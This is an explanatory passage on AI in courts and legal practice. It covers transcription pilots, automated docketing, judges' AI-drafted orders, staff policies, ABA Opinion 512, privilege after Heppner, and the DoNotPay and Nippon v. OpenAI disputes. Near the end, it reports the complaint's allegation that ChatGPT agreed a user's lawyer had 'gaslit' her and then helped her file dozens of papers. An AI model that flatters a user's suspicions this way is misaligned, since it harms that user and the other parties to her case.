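The transcript accounts for about a quarter of the time saved. This is an estimate, because the averages may cover slightly different groups of appeals, and the pilot total in the slides' chart differs a little from the 30.85 days in the text. The table also doesn't show whether a court reporter with a five-day deadline could have done the same for these hearings. Still, the faster transcript was probably necessary to meet a 90-day commitment, because the old average of 47.6 days would have used up more than half of that time before anyone could write a brief.

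The pilot has continued under slightly less strict rules. The Indiana Supreme Court's *Order Modifying the Marion County Expedited Mental Health Appeals Pilot Project* (2025) made it easier to file reply briefs and allowed parties to ask the appeals court to reconsider. In its *Order Extending the Marion County Expedited Mental Health Appeals Pilot Project* (2026), issued in August, the court called the project "very successful" and extended it to 28 February 2027. The court is considering whether to make the procedure permanent. Neither order includes results for later cases, but the court's *Commitment of A.D* (2026) gives one example. A court committed a woman on 22 December 2025, and the Court of Appeals decided her case 43 days later, on 3 February.

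One of the original reasons for speed has become less important, because the Indiana Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that people can usually appeal a commitment even after it expires (The Indiana Lawyer, *Indiana Supreme Court bolsters individual rights in mental health commitment cases*). A fast appeal can still release someone whom a court should not have committed, instead of only correcting the record afterwards.

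### The transcript that a Virginia court would not release

Judge Timothy McEvoy of Virginia reached a different result in *Fairfax v. Fairfax*, a child custody case. On 22 May 2026 he refused to release the machine-made transcript of the trial to a writer who was neither a party nor a witness, as Reason's *Court Refuses to Release Auto-Generated Transcript in Justin Fairfax Child Custody Trial* (2026) reports. The Fairfax County court had recently begun giving parties such transcripts of its audio recordings for information only. Nobody proofreads them, and nobody may rely on them unless all the parties agree and the court makes a further order.

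McEvoy had reviewed the transcript and found it "replete with errors, omissions, and other inaccuracies". The judge was concerned that readers would misunderstand the trial and that this could harm the children. A qualified court reporter had attended, so the parties could get a certified transcript. Reason notes that a certified transcript would presumably cost at least hundreds of dollars, so the refusal is a more serious obstacle for an independent writer than it may seem.

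The Virginia and Indiana decisions don't necessarily conflict. In Indiana, the lawyers and judges receive the recording along with the text, and they can return to a court reporter if the text is inadequate. In Virginia, someone who had not attended the trial wanted an unchecked transcript of a sensitive case when a better transcript was available. The decisions also don't show that Indiana's software is more accurate, because neither court published an error count.

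### Proposals for common rules

The National Center for State Courts, a non-profit that supports state courts, studied AI transcription, and its study became public in October 2026. The Williamsburg Independent's *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* (2026) reports that the technology is emerging as a promising way to make transcripts more available, but that the center also identified risks. Better availability is the strongest reason to use AI where there would otherwise be no transcript, as in many of California's unreported hearings, but a weaker reason in a case like *Fairfax*, where a reporter was present.

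The British justice minister Sarah Sackman has said that courts must have procedures for finding, challenging and correcting errors before they use AI transcripts more widely, according to Solicitor News. She did not say what those procedures would be. Indiana's link between each cited page and the recording is one workable example, though it helps only with passages that someone thinks to check.

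A bill in the US Congress would require a study of the problem before rules are set. The U.S. Senate's *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Roger Wicker introduced in March, would create a 15-person task force to report within 18 months on accuracy, costs, security and the treatment of accents and speech impediments. The 11 members from outside the federal government could not work for or receive money from AI companies. One of them would have to belong to a professional association that specialises in making the court record, and the bill does not bar people who earn their living from court reporting.

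The task force would also consider whether AI-made transcripts should carry a permanent label, and whether each file should record which program and version produced it and what the program changed. That information would have helped in *Williams v. State*, where the Indiana appeals judges could only guess whether AI had contributed to the faulty transcript. A log of changes would be especially useful when a language model revises speech recognition output, because an editor could compare both versions with the audio.

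The bill draws an unclear line between "AI speech-to-text technology" and "automatic speech recognition technology", which it defines as working without AI. Modern speech recognition is a form of AI, so the second category would cover few current products, and a vendor could argue about which label applied to its software. The bill will lapse unless the current Congress, which ends in January 2027, passes it.

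## Automation in clerks' offices and judges' chambers

Courts have automated docketing much more readily than transcription. Some clerks' offices already accept and docket filings that no person has read. In judges' chambers, AI mostly helps with research and drafting. In 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had used AI to prepare.

### From upload to docket entry

When a Texas lawyer uploads a document, it enters a review queue, where a clerk normally checks it before it reaches the docket. Tyler Technologies' *Robotic Processing Automation (RPA) in Tarrant County* (2024), a vendor's presentation to the state's Judicial Council, describes five programs, or "robots", that do this work instead. Suppose the bakery had sued the oven manufacturer in Tarrant County, and the manufacturer's lawyer files an answer:

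1. The first program finds the new envelope, meaning the documents uploaded together, and locks it for automated review.
2. The second downloads the PDF and works out from its wording and layout that it is an answer.
3. The third compares the document with the details the lawyer typed into the filing form. If the lawyer chose "motion" from the menu, the two will not match.
4. The fourth makes any corrections and accepts, returns or rejects the envelope.
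5. The fifth updates the docket in the clerk's own case management system.

The software also translates the state's standard filing codes into the county's local ones and moves the court's stamp to a blank part of the page.

Filings need a separate check for confidential data. The federal rules leave this check to the filer, but Florida also requires its court clerks to check every filing, a duty that Courthouse News calls unique among the states. Small clerks' offices in Florida have told reporters that they lack the staff for it.

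In Charlotte County, Florida, a program called Intellidact AI checks each filing for errors and extracts the data the clerk needs. According to Smart Cities Connect, it passes any questionable filing to staff, and their corrections go back into the system.

### Choosing a confidence threshold

This kind of software typically gives each classification a confidence score, and the court decides how high the score must be for a filing to skip human review. The figures in this table are invented and assume that an office receives 10,000 filings a month, a clerk needs two minutes to review each one, and clerks correct every mistake in the filings they review.

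| Minimum score | Filings that skip review | Errors among them | Filings that clerks review | Clerks' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 4,000 | 20 | 6,000 | 200 hours |
| 0.90 | 7,000 | 110 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 0.70 | 9,000 | 350 | 1,000 | 33 hours |

Lowering the threshold from 0.98 to 0.90 saves 100 hours and adds 90 errors. Lowering it further to 0.70 saves only 67 more hours and adds 240 more errors, because the remaining filings are difficult for the software.

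Clerks also make mistakes. If they got 2% of the filings they handled wrong, the totals would be 140, 170 and 370 errors. The strictest threshold would then prevent only 30 more errors a month than the middle one, but would take 100 more hours.

A confidence score of 0.98 does not necessarily mean that the software is right 98% of the time. To measure its accuracy, staff have to check a random sample of the filings that skipped review, much as lawyers sample the discarded documents in document review. Otherwise the office learns of an error only when somebody complains. Tyler Technologies' *Dallas County Proves AI Can Work Responsibly at Scale* praises software for applying the same logic every time, whereas clerks used to differ. That consistency is an advantage, but it also means that a faulty rule will produce the same error in every similar filing.

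### Results from Palm Beach County and Texas

Palm Beach County, Florida, began testing its software on a few types of document in 2018. Staff trained it on hundreds of documents and then audited everything it had organised. *Humanizing Justice* (Brunette, Thomson Reuters) reports that the software was 98% to 99% accurate, far more accurate than the employees, and that five robots did the work of 19 people. *Guardrails for the Future* (O'Malley, 2025) reports that by August 2025 the software was processing more than a third of the county's e-filed documents. Slides from the South Dakota Unified Judicial System report that 42% of the county's e-filed documents are not reviewed by a human and that nine robots do the work of 45 full-time employees.

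The accuracy figure comes from a secondary account of a pilot on a limited set of documents, so it may not apply to the wider range of documents the county handles now. No recent audit appears to be public.

Brunette says the software freed employees for more thoughtful jobs with better prospects. The clerk's office has plenty of other work. Its *Summary of Expenditure Details* for 2025–26 lists 427.1 full-time-equivalent posts in court services, and Palm Beach County Clerk (2025) advertises free appointments with "navigators" who help people complete court forms. *Clerk's Office Recognized for Embracing AI* (Palm Beach County Clerk, 2025) reports that the office has also extended AI to applications for indigent status. A mistake on one of these applications could be more serious than a wrong docket code, because indigent status generally decides whether a person can avoid court fees or get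 a free lawyer.

In Texas, the same family of software was right about 60% of the time before it had learned from local data and almost 95% of the time afterwards, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Improving document processing with automation*. The centre says this is better than human performance but does not give the human figure. According to a fuller account in the centre's *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025), the courts started with a single case type, had staff review and correct the software's decisions, and moved to busier case types as the results improved.

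The Texas and Palm Beach figures may measure different things, which could be why the Texas figure looks worse. Neither account explains what counted as an error. If each filing has five details to get right, such as the case number and document type, 99% accuracy on each detail could mean that only about 95% of filings are entirely right.

Tyler's slides give more detail on Tarrant County for the year to April 2024:

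| | County courts at law | Probate courts |
|---|---|---|
| All filings | 93,593 | 78,064 |
| Filings the robots processed | 18,358 (20%) | 12,755 (16%) |
| Of those, returned to the filer | 220 (1.2%) | 228 (1.8%) |

Many of the returned filings presumably had real defects, and some that the robots accepted may have had defects too, so the return rate cannot be read as an error rate.

The robots handled 23,861 envelopes, and a Texas clerk takes an average of 2.15 minutes to review one, so they saved about 855 hours of review time a year, or less than half of one full-time job. The total saving is somewhat larger because this figure leaves out the time needed to update the county's own docket. Still, the company overstates the labour saved when it calls the robots the "top producing resource" in both offices.

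Filers gained more from the speed. The robots helped cut the intake period from 48 hours to minutes, according to Tyler. But the staff who handle the next steps arrived on Monday mornings to find two and a half days' worth of approved filings and felt permanently behind, so the court now runs the software only during business hours.

### When a filing goes wrong

Wrongly returning a document can do more harm than accepting one with a small mistake. If software misreads a case number and returns a manufacturer's answer to a lawsuit on the last day for filing, the manufacturer's lawyer may not see the notice until the deadline has passed. Some courts let a corrected document keep its original filing date, but somebody still has to notice and fix the problem, and a self-represented litigant may not understand what went wrong.

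Putting a document in the wrong category can also cause delay. A request for protection from a violent partner could wait among routine motions if the software does not flag it as urgent. If a program marks a sealed document as public, the clerk can restrict it again but cannot recall the copies people have made. If it wrongly marks an arrest report as sealed, a defence lawyer who cannot open the report may be unable to advise a client in jail.

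A court could reduce the risk by letting software accept filings but having a clerk confirm every return or rejection. In Tarrant County this would have added 448 checks in a year, or about 16 hours of work at the state's average speed. Urgent and sealed filings could also go straight to a person, whatever their confidence score.

Automation can make many errors even when a court starts with simple documents. Tyler Technologies' *On the Docket* describes a county that automated low-volume, uncomplicated filings, such as changes of address, and reached 85% accuracy. About one filing in seven was therefore wrong, though the company presents the result as a success. That error rate may be acceptable while clerks check every filing, but it would be far too high if they didn't.

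### Sorting appeals in Texas

In September 2025, Texas's Fifth Court of Appeals, in Dallas, asked vendors for software to make a more consequential classification, sorting appeals into those that need oral argument and those the judges can decide from the written briefs. The system would also write case summaries for the judges. The court's *Request for Information (RFI)* set a deadline of 31 May 2026 for a working system, with training and refinement until the end of August. The court does not appear to have published any results.

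The software would learn from past cases, so a high accuracy score might mean only that it matches the court's earlier decisions. If judges used to deny argument too often in some kinds of case, the software could learn to do the same. The parties would also have little chance to object, since they might never know that a program had recommended against argument.

The request addresses some of this by requiring human review of all the system's output and asking vendors how they would prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough thought. It also calls for a log of the model version, the instructions, the recommendation, the human review and the final decision. The court could use that log to count how often judges overrule the software, though a rate near zero would mean either that the software is very good or that judges have stopped checking it.

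### Court chatbots and legal advice

A chatbot for court employees is easier to introduce than one for the public, because a new clerk who gets a strange answer can ask a colleague. The Superior Court in Orange County, California, loaded 150 civil procedures into a staff chatbot called Eva and cut training for new employees from two or three months to two or three weeks, according to the South Dakota slides.

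Alaska's court system set out to build a chatbot to guide the public through probate, the process of settling a dead person's estate. The project was supposed to take three months, but by early 2026 it had taken well over a year and three months. Aubrie Souza of the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) attributed the delay to the due diligence needed to get the chatbot right. The NCSC's *NCSC’s national leadership on AI in the courts draws major media attention* does not report how often the chatbot's answers were wrong in testing. The delay suggests that building an acceptable chatbot was much harder than the court expected, but it does not show whether the finished product is safe.

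Another difficulty, besides accuracy, is that court staff may give legal information but not legal advice. They can explain which form opens a probate case, what it costs and where to file it. They should not tell someone whether to open a case or what to write on the form to get the best result. One Palm Beach court division states in its *AN Divisional Instructions* that neither the court nor the judge's assistant can provide legal assistance to anyone. It directs people without lawyers to self-help centres and legal aid.

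An experienced clerk can tell when a conversation is moving from legal information to legal advice. A person might ask an Alaska probate chatbot for the right form, then mention that the estate includes a house and a disputed debt, and then ask whether to pay the debt first. A language model will usually try to answer, so the developers have to design the chatbot to decline requests for advice. If the limits are too strict, it will also refuse questions that a clerk would answer.

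### AI in judges' chambers

More than 60% of the 112 federal judges who answered a survey had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that legal research was the most common use for the judges (30%) and for others in their chambers (39.8%). Document review came next, at about 16% for each group. The judges may not know about all of their staff's AI use, so the figures for staff could be too low.

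The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* describes interviews with 13 state and federal judges in late 2025. All 13 used generative AI, which is unsurprising because the interviewers chose early adopters. They used it mainly for low-risk work such as speeches, training materials and meeting notes. Some also used it to summarise filings, suggest questions for oral argument or draft opinions, but they asked for a draft opinion only after deciding the case themselves.

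Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that several judges compared the software to a judicial intern and asked it only questions whose general answer they already knew. Many had seen it invent a case or misdescribe a real one. Some had stopped using it for legal research because checking the results took as long as doing the research themselves. If that experience is typical, AI will save a law clerk less time on research than on summarising documents the clerk already knows well.

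In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* reported that federal judges were increasingly trying AI for jury instructions and procedural histories. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, had used it during a hearing to research a question that had just come up. An answer obtained during a hearing gets less checking than a draft opinion, which several people may review over several days.

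### The orders that two federal judges withdrew

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals's court in New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against CorMedix. Three weeks later, a defence lawyer wrote to the court to point out mistakes in it. Neals (2025) explained in a letter to the courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research. The intern had not told anyone and had broken both the judge's policy and the law school's.

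Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued the second order, a temporary restraining order, on 20 July 2025 in a case brought by a teachers' union. Such an order stops someone from acting until the court can hold a fuller hearing. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. The defendants asked for corrections, and the court replaced the order three days after issuing it.

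The two orders misquoted state law, mentioned people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Wingate at first called the errors in his order "clerical". He later explained that he meant a failure to confirm facts, not a flaw in the legal reasoning, but most readers would take the word to mean a typing mistake.

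Both judges blamed human error. They wrote that their chambers normally put every draft through several reviews, including a citation check, and that someone had docketed an early draft by mistake. This explanation is plausible, but neither judge's letter explains how an unreviewed draft reached the docket. If it is correct, the drafts skipped the usual reviews, so the incidents don't show whether those reviews would have caught the errors. The defendants' lawyers found the errors in both cases.

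The judges then removed the faulty orders from public view so that nobody would rely on them. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, had asked them to restore the originals to the docket to preserve a transparent history, according to the committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Both concerns are reasonable, and a court could address them by leaving the order on the docket with "withdrawn" stamped on every page.

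### Why courts rarely punish their own false citations

Rule 11, the usual basis for fining lawyers who cite invented cases, does not cover judges. In a letter to Senator Grassley, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described the penalties available against lawyers but no equivalent for a judge who signs a faulty order.

The party harmed by a false citation in an order can ask the judge to correct it, or can appeal. Both take time and money, and Rule 11 does not let that party recover the cost from the court. Congress can ask questions, as Grassley did, but can remove a federal judge only by impeachment. The judge can discipline the law clerk or intern, usually in private. Neals and Wingate both wrote that they had taken "appropriate action" over their staff's conduct but did not say what it was.

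Yet an error is more serious in an order than in a brief, because a brief only asks the court to do something, while an order binds the parties until a court changes it. In Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026), Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana said that if there is something wrong in an order that judges sign, "that's the law". Grassley gave the same reason for holding federal judges to a higher standard than lawyers. Because few formal penalties are available, that standard depends mostly on what each court requires of its staff before an order goes out.

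### Rules for court staff

Federal courts have guidance on AI but no single set of binding rules. The administrative office sent interim guidance to all judges and staff on 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's faulty order. The guidance advises against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and calls for extreme caution when using it on novel legal questions. Each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

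New York's policy is stricter and applies to every judge and employee in the state court system. The text, published with the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025), limits staff to a list of approved products and bars them from using any of these until they have completed training. The table compares these rules with the ones the two judges described for their own chambers:

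| | Tools | Limits on use | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal interim guidance | Encourages courts to define tasks for locally approved tools | Cautions against delegating core judicial functions | Recommends verifying all output |
| New York | Approved list only | No judicial decision-making; no confidential information or court filings in public tools | Requires users to review and correct all output |
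| Neals's chambers | Citation checker that includes AI | No generative AI for researching or drafting opinions and orders | Several levels of review |
| Wingate's chambers | Citation checker that includes AI | None mentioned | A second law clerk reviews every draft, with printed copies of all cited cases |

New York's list includes the free version of ChatGPT, but the policy says that general-purpose AI is unsuitable for legal research and writing, where free models have often invented cases. It also bars staff from uploading any court filing to a public tool, even if the filing is public, because a court might seal it later. This leaves ChatGPT for work such as job descriptions and speeches. These rules would have barred Wingate's law clerk from using Perplexity, which was not on the October 2025 list, and from uploading the case documents to it.

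A complete ban on AI is difficult to write because legal research products now include it. Neals distinguishes generative AI that drafts text from ordinary research tools whose AI features users can't avoid. That distinction may not last, since the same research product can find a case, summarise it and draft a paragraph about it. New York takes a simpler approach and tells users to verify anything AI produces, even on an established legal research platform.

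California leaves more of the choice to each court. California Courts (2025) outlines a model policy that lets a court ban generative AI or allow it with restrictions. The policy covers any use by court staff, but it covers use by judges only for tasks outside their role of deciding cases. The National Center for State Courts sorts uses by risk. It rates legal research and drafting opinions as moderate-risk uses, where a person must verify the work, and says courts should never automate decisions about life, imprisonment, family or housing.

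Many chambers had no written rule. In the federal survey, one in three judges permitted AI, 17.6% discouraged it, 20% formally prohibited it and 24.1% had no official policy, according to the ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows*. More than 45% said their court administration had offered no training. Neals's ban was only verbal when the intern used ChatGPT, and he has since put it in writing.

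A written ban might have stopped the intern from using AI, but it would not have kept an unreviewed draft off the docket. Wingate's requirement for printed cases is a stronger safeguard, because a clerk who has to print every cited decision will discover that an invented one does not exist, but it still depends on the draft going through review. The most direct safeguard, which neither judge mentioned in his letter, would be a docketing system that blocks an order from publication until the judge has personally released the final version.

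## Professional rules on who may do legal work and who answers for it

Under American and English rules, a law firm may use an AI system's draft in place of a paralegal's if a lawyer supervises the work and takes responsibility for it. Lawyers have delegated drafting to people without a licence for well over a century, and neither country's rules require a human to write the first draft. When a chatbot is sold directly to the public, usually no lawyer supervises its work or takes responsibility for it, and courts and legislatures are still working out when that makes it illegal.

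### A paralegal's draft and a machine's draft

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' organisation, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. They have no force until a state adopts them, but every state's rules draw on them to some degree. Lawyers who break their state's rules can lose the right to practise.

Suppose the bakery's lawyer asks a language model, instead of a paralegal, to draft the complaint. Rule 5.5 forbids lawyers to help anyone practise law without a licence, but the official comment on that rule lets them delegate work to paraprofessionals as long as they supervise it and remain responsible for it. Rule 5.3 sets out the supervision required. In 2012 the ABA changed "nonlawyer assistants" in its title to "nonlawyer assistance", and the comments now give examples of outside services, such as a company that stores client files online. Software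 fits the new wording whether or not it counts as an assistant.

Rule 5.3 requires a supervising lawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that a paralegal's conduct is compatible with a lawyer's duties. The lawyer is responsible for a paralegal's misconduct if the lawyer ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. A paralegal's mistake does not by itself make the lawyer guilty of misconduct.

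In July 2024 the ABA applied the rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is advisory, but state bars often follow the ABA's reading:

| Model Rule | What Opinion 512 expects of a lawyer who uses AI |
|---|---|
| 1.1, competence | Understand the tool's abilities and limits, and verify its output as far as the tool and the task require |
| 1.6, confidentiality | Get the client's informed consent before entering client information into a tool that learns from what users type |
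| 3.3, candour to the court | Check legal authorities and arguments before filing, and correct any false statement |
| 5.1 and 5.3, supervision | Set a clear policy on AI and train the lawyers and staff who use it |
| 1.5, fees | Charge for the time actually spent |

Rule 3.3 covers *knowingly* false statements, so a lawyer who files an invented case without checking it may not have broken that rule yet. But the lawyer has probably failed the duty of competence, and breaks Rule 3.3 if they discover the case is false and don't correct it. Court rules on signed filings, such as Rule 11, also apply.

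Software differs most from a paralegal in confidentiality. A paralegal who knows that a client would secretly settle for $90,000 can keep quiet about it. A tool that trains on its users' inputs could in principle reveal it to someone else. The ABA therefore considers a standard sentence in the engagement letter insufficient for the client's informed consent to using such a tool. A contract that bars the vendor from training on the firm's data removes much of the risk, but the lawyer has to read the contract to confirm that it does so.

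### How review time limits the saving

Opinion 512 does not always require lawyers to check everything an AI tool produces. In its example, a lawyer who needs summaries of many long contracts can read a small subset, compare those contracts with the tool's summaries and, if the summaries are accurate, rely on the tool for the rest. Document review uses the same kind of sampling. Sampling works less well for a single brief. A correct first paragraph is weak evidence that the tenth is correct, so somebody has to check the whole draft.

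The cost of that check decides whether the substitution is worthwhile. Suppose a paralegal costs the firm $60 an hour and a lawyer $200, and the AI system costs almost nothing. These figures are invented, as are the hours:

| Who drafts and who checks | Paralegal's time | Lawyer's time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal drafts, lawyer reviews | 6 hours | 1.5 hours | $660 |
| AI drafts, lawyer does all the checking | None | 3 hours | $600 |
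| AI drafts, paralegal checks, lawyer reviews | 3 hours | 1.5 hours | $480 |

Removing six hours of work saves only $60 if the lawyer needs an extra hour and a half to find the errors. The break-even point is:

Extra lawyer time = paralegal hours × (paralegal's cost ÷ lawyer's cost) = 6 × (60 ÷ 200) = 1.8 hours

Beyond that, the AI draft costs more than the paralegal's. The cheapest arrangement in this example, which the rules allow, keeps the paralegal but uses half as many hours. There are no published measurements of review time, so nobody can say which row is typical.

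Billing rules affect whether the firm or its clients get the saving from AI. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who spends fifteen minutes entering information into a tool may bill for those fifteen minutes and for the time spent reviewing the result. Opinion 512 adds that an unchanged flat fee may become unreasonable if the tool makes the work much faster. North Carolina's state bar took the same view of hourly billing in an opinion later in 2024, and Texas's ethics committee addressed similar issues in Opinion 705 in 2025. A firm that bills by the hour therefore has to pass much of the saving to its clients, so it has less reason to adopt AI tools than a firm that charges fixed fees.

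### Unqualified staff in English litigation

In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, the English Court of Appeal had to decide how closely a lawyer must supervise delegated work. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, a person who carries on "the conduct of litigation" without authorisation commits a crime. The law firm had sued two former clients over unpaid fees. Mr Middleton, an unauthorised employee of the firm's solicitors, handled the claim under the supervision of a solicitor, Mr Ashall.

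In September 2025 the High Court held that unqualified staff could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. The ruling threatened a common practice. In *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives*, Birss (2026) describes experienced clerks who draft routine debt claims and start them through the court's online system. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, first argued that a solicitor had to approve every claim before a clerk issued it, even if the time limit was about to expire and nobody could reach the solicitor. Birss noted that, on this view, many solicitors would have risked committing a crime each time their staff issued a claim.

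The Court of Appeal reversed the decision on 31 March 2026. Birss reasoned that the "conduct of litigation" means the tasks, while to "carry on" means to direct, control and be responsible for them. A clerk who issues a claim on a solicitor's behalf performs the task, but the solicitor carries on the litigation. Birss relied on a practice of delegation that the courts had recognised since at least 1883, and found no sign that Parliament meant to end it in 2007.

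The amount of supervision depends on the work. According to the Court of Appeal's public summary of *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), some tasks need approval in advance, but in routine cases the solicitor may only need to hold regular meetings and sample the work. The ruling also protects law centres, which give free or cheap help. Taylor Wessing's *Who can do what in litigation* (2026) reports that they have up to five unauthorised staff for each authorised person. Lady Justice Andrews added that an offence still occurs if the unqualified person is not really acting for the solicitor, so a solicitor cannot simply lend their name to someone else's business.

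*Mazur* was about people, but its reasoning seems to apply to software too. If a solicitor may check only a sample of the routine debt claims a clerk drafts, then checking a sample should presumably sometimes be enough for claims a program drafts. A regulator might reasonably ask for larger samples at first, because one fault in a program can affect every claim it drafts.

Firms and senior lawyers can also be held responsible for a junior colleague's use of AI. In *Cork v Smith*, a junior solicitor used an AI tool, which the firm was piloting, to research and write a letter to the High Court. Clarkslegal's *Litigation and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the firm submitted two AI-generated letters containing false information, and that the court publicly admonished the firm, a senior associate and a partner. *Training officers of the court in the age of AI* (Mason, 2026) reports that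 the judgment, published on 22 May 2026, alarmed many law firm leaders.

People without a solicitor may conduct their own litigation but cannot delegate it to an unauthorised helper, although anyone may do mechanical tasks such as delivering a claim form. A company whose software files claims for such people would have to show that its role is closer to delivering documents than to representing them. The Court of Appeal listed legal advice about court proceedings among the tasks unlikely to count as conducting litigation, so a chatbot that only gives advice faces fewer obstacles in England than in the United States.

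### Privilege and *United States v. Heppner*

Attorney–client privilege protects confidential legal advice from disclosure. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation, especially material that would reveal the lawyer's thinking. Both can cover a paralegal who works for the lawyer, but a client who consults a chatbot alone may have neither protection.

After Bradley Heppner, a company executive, learned that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation, he used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to write reports on possible defences, and entered information from his lawyers. FBI agents later seized about 31 of these documents from his home. His lawyers argued that he had written the reports to share and discuss with counsel, and had then shared them, but conceded that they had not told him to use Claude.

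In Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, a New York federal judge ruled that prosecutors could read the documents. Privilege failed for three reasons, although Rakoff called the last of them a closer question:

- Claude is not a lawyer, which Rakoff considered enough to decide the point.
- The conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose data to third parties, including regulators.
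- Heppner used Claude on his own initiative, so what mattered was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. His plan to discuss the results with his lawyers did not count.

Heppner's documents did not become privileged when he later sent them to his lawyers. He also gave up the privilege over any privileged information he typed in, as he would have by telling any other outsider. The work-product claim failed because his lawyers had not prepared or requested the documents, and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time.

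Rakoff wrote in the ruling that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like a skilled professional acting as the lawyer's agent. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists other open questions, including a lawyer's own use of AI and the use of tools that are not available to the public. *Heppner* is therefore weak authority against a firm that drafts with software under a confidentiality agreement.

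Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the decision flawed and a threat to the legal help AI can provide. They ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would lose privilege too. Their objection is strongest against the confidentiality reasoning, because lawyers use email and cloud storage every day, and the companies that provide them may also have to disclose customers' data. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the result. On the facts, the result is easier to defend than the confidentiality reasoning, because Heppner discussed his case at length with an AI tool that was neither his lawyer nor engaged by his lawyer.

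Earlier in 2026, a federal court in Michigan reached a contrasting result when it protected a self-represented litigant's use of ChatGPT as work product. Unlike Heppner, who was a criminal defendant with counsel, this litigant was in a civil case and had no lawyer who could have directed the work. The federal civil rule covers documents that a party prepares for litigation.

If the bakery's owner pastes the lawyer's assessment of the case into a personal chatbot account and asks whether it sounds right, the oven manufacturer may later demand the conversation. A court that followed Rakoff might order the owner to hand it over.

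### Chatbots that sell legal help to the public

Unauthorized practice of law means giving legal advice or representation without the required licence. Americans have not always restricted it. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, describes an 1842 New Hampshire law that gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise. Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent. The court saw the licensing law as protection against the "unskillfulness of pretenders". In 1917 the state also banned corporations from providing legal services.

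The best-known action against a legal chatbot came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, and did not use these laws. DoNotPay had advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed at the level of a human lawyer and had hired no lawyers to check its quality. DoNotPay's website also displayed praise credited to the Los Angeles Times. The quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a blog that the newspaper hosts for young people, according to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024).

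ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations. The FTC (2025) approved the final order by five votes to none. The order requires the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. DoNotPay may no longer claim that its product matches a human lawyer's work without evidence to back the claim up. The order does not stop DoNotPay from selling legal help. California's state bar had separately claimed that the company was practising law without a licence, but the FTC does not enforce state licensing laws.

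*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in Chicago in March 2026, raises the licensing question. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life. When she asked about reopening the case a year later, her lawyer said the settlement ruled it out. According to the complaint, she uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT, asked whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her, and fired her lawyers after ChatGPT agreed. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that, according to the complaint, she then filed 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements with ChatGPT's help, followed by a new lawsuit.

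Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) reports that Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, abuse of process and unlicensed practice. Nippon wants $10 million in punitive damages and an order permanently barring ChatGPT from giving individuals legal advice, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*. In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and predicts words, so it cannot have the knowledge or intent the claims require. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which is responsible for its tool. It also cites OpenAI's description of "hyperfocused" AI agents that hacked another company.

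OpenAI can praise ChatGPT as a legal aid and also call it a mere word generator without contradicting itself, although Kalish accuses it of doing so. A book of legal forms can help a litigant without intending anything. OpenAI's argument is weaker on the licensing claim, because intent matters mostly to the claims about the contract and the abuse of process. The licensing claim depends more on what service the company provides. The 1917 ban on corporate legal services would fit that claim better, but Nippon relied on an older statute aimed at unlicensed individuals. The court could therefore rule for OpenAI without deciding whether a company may offer legal advice through a chatbot. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

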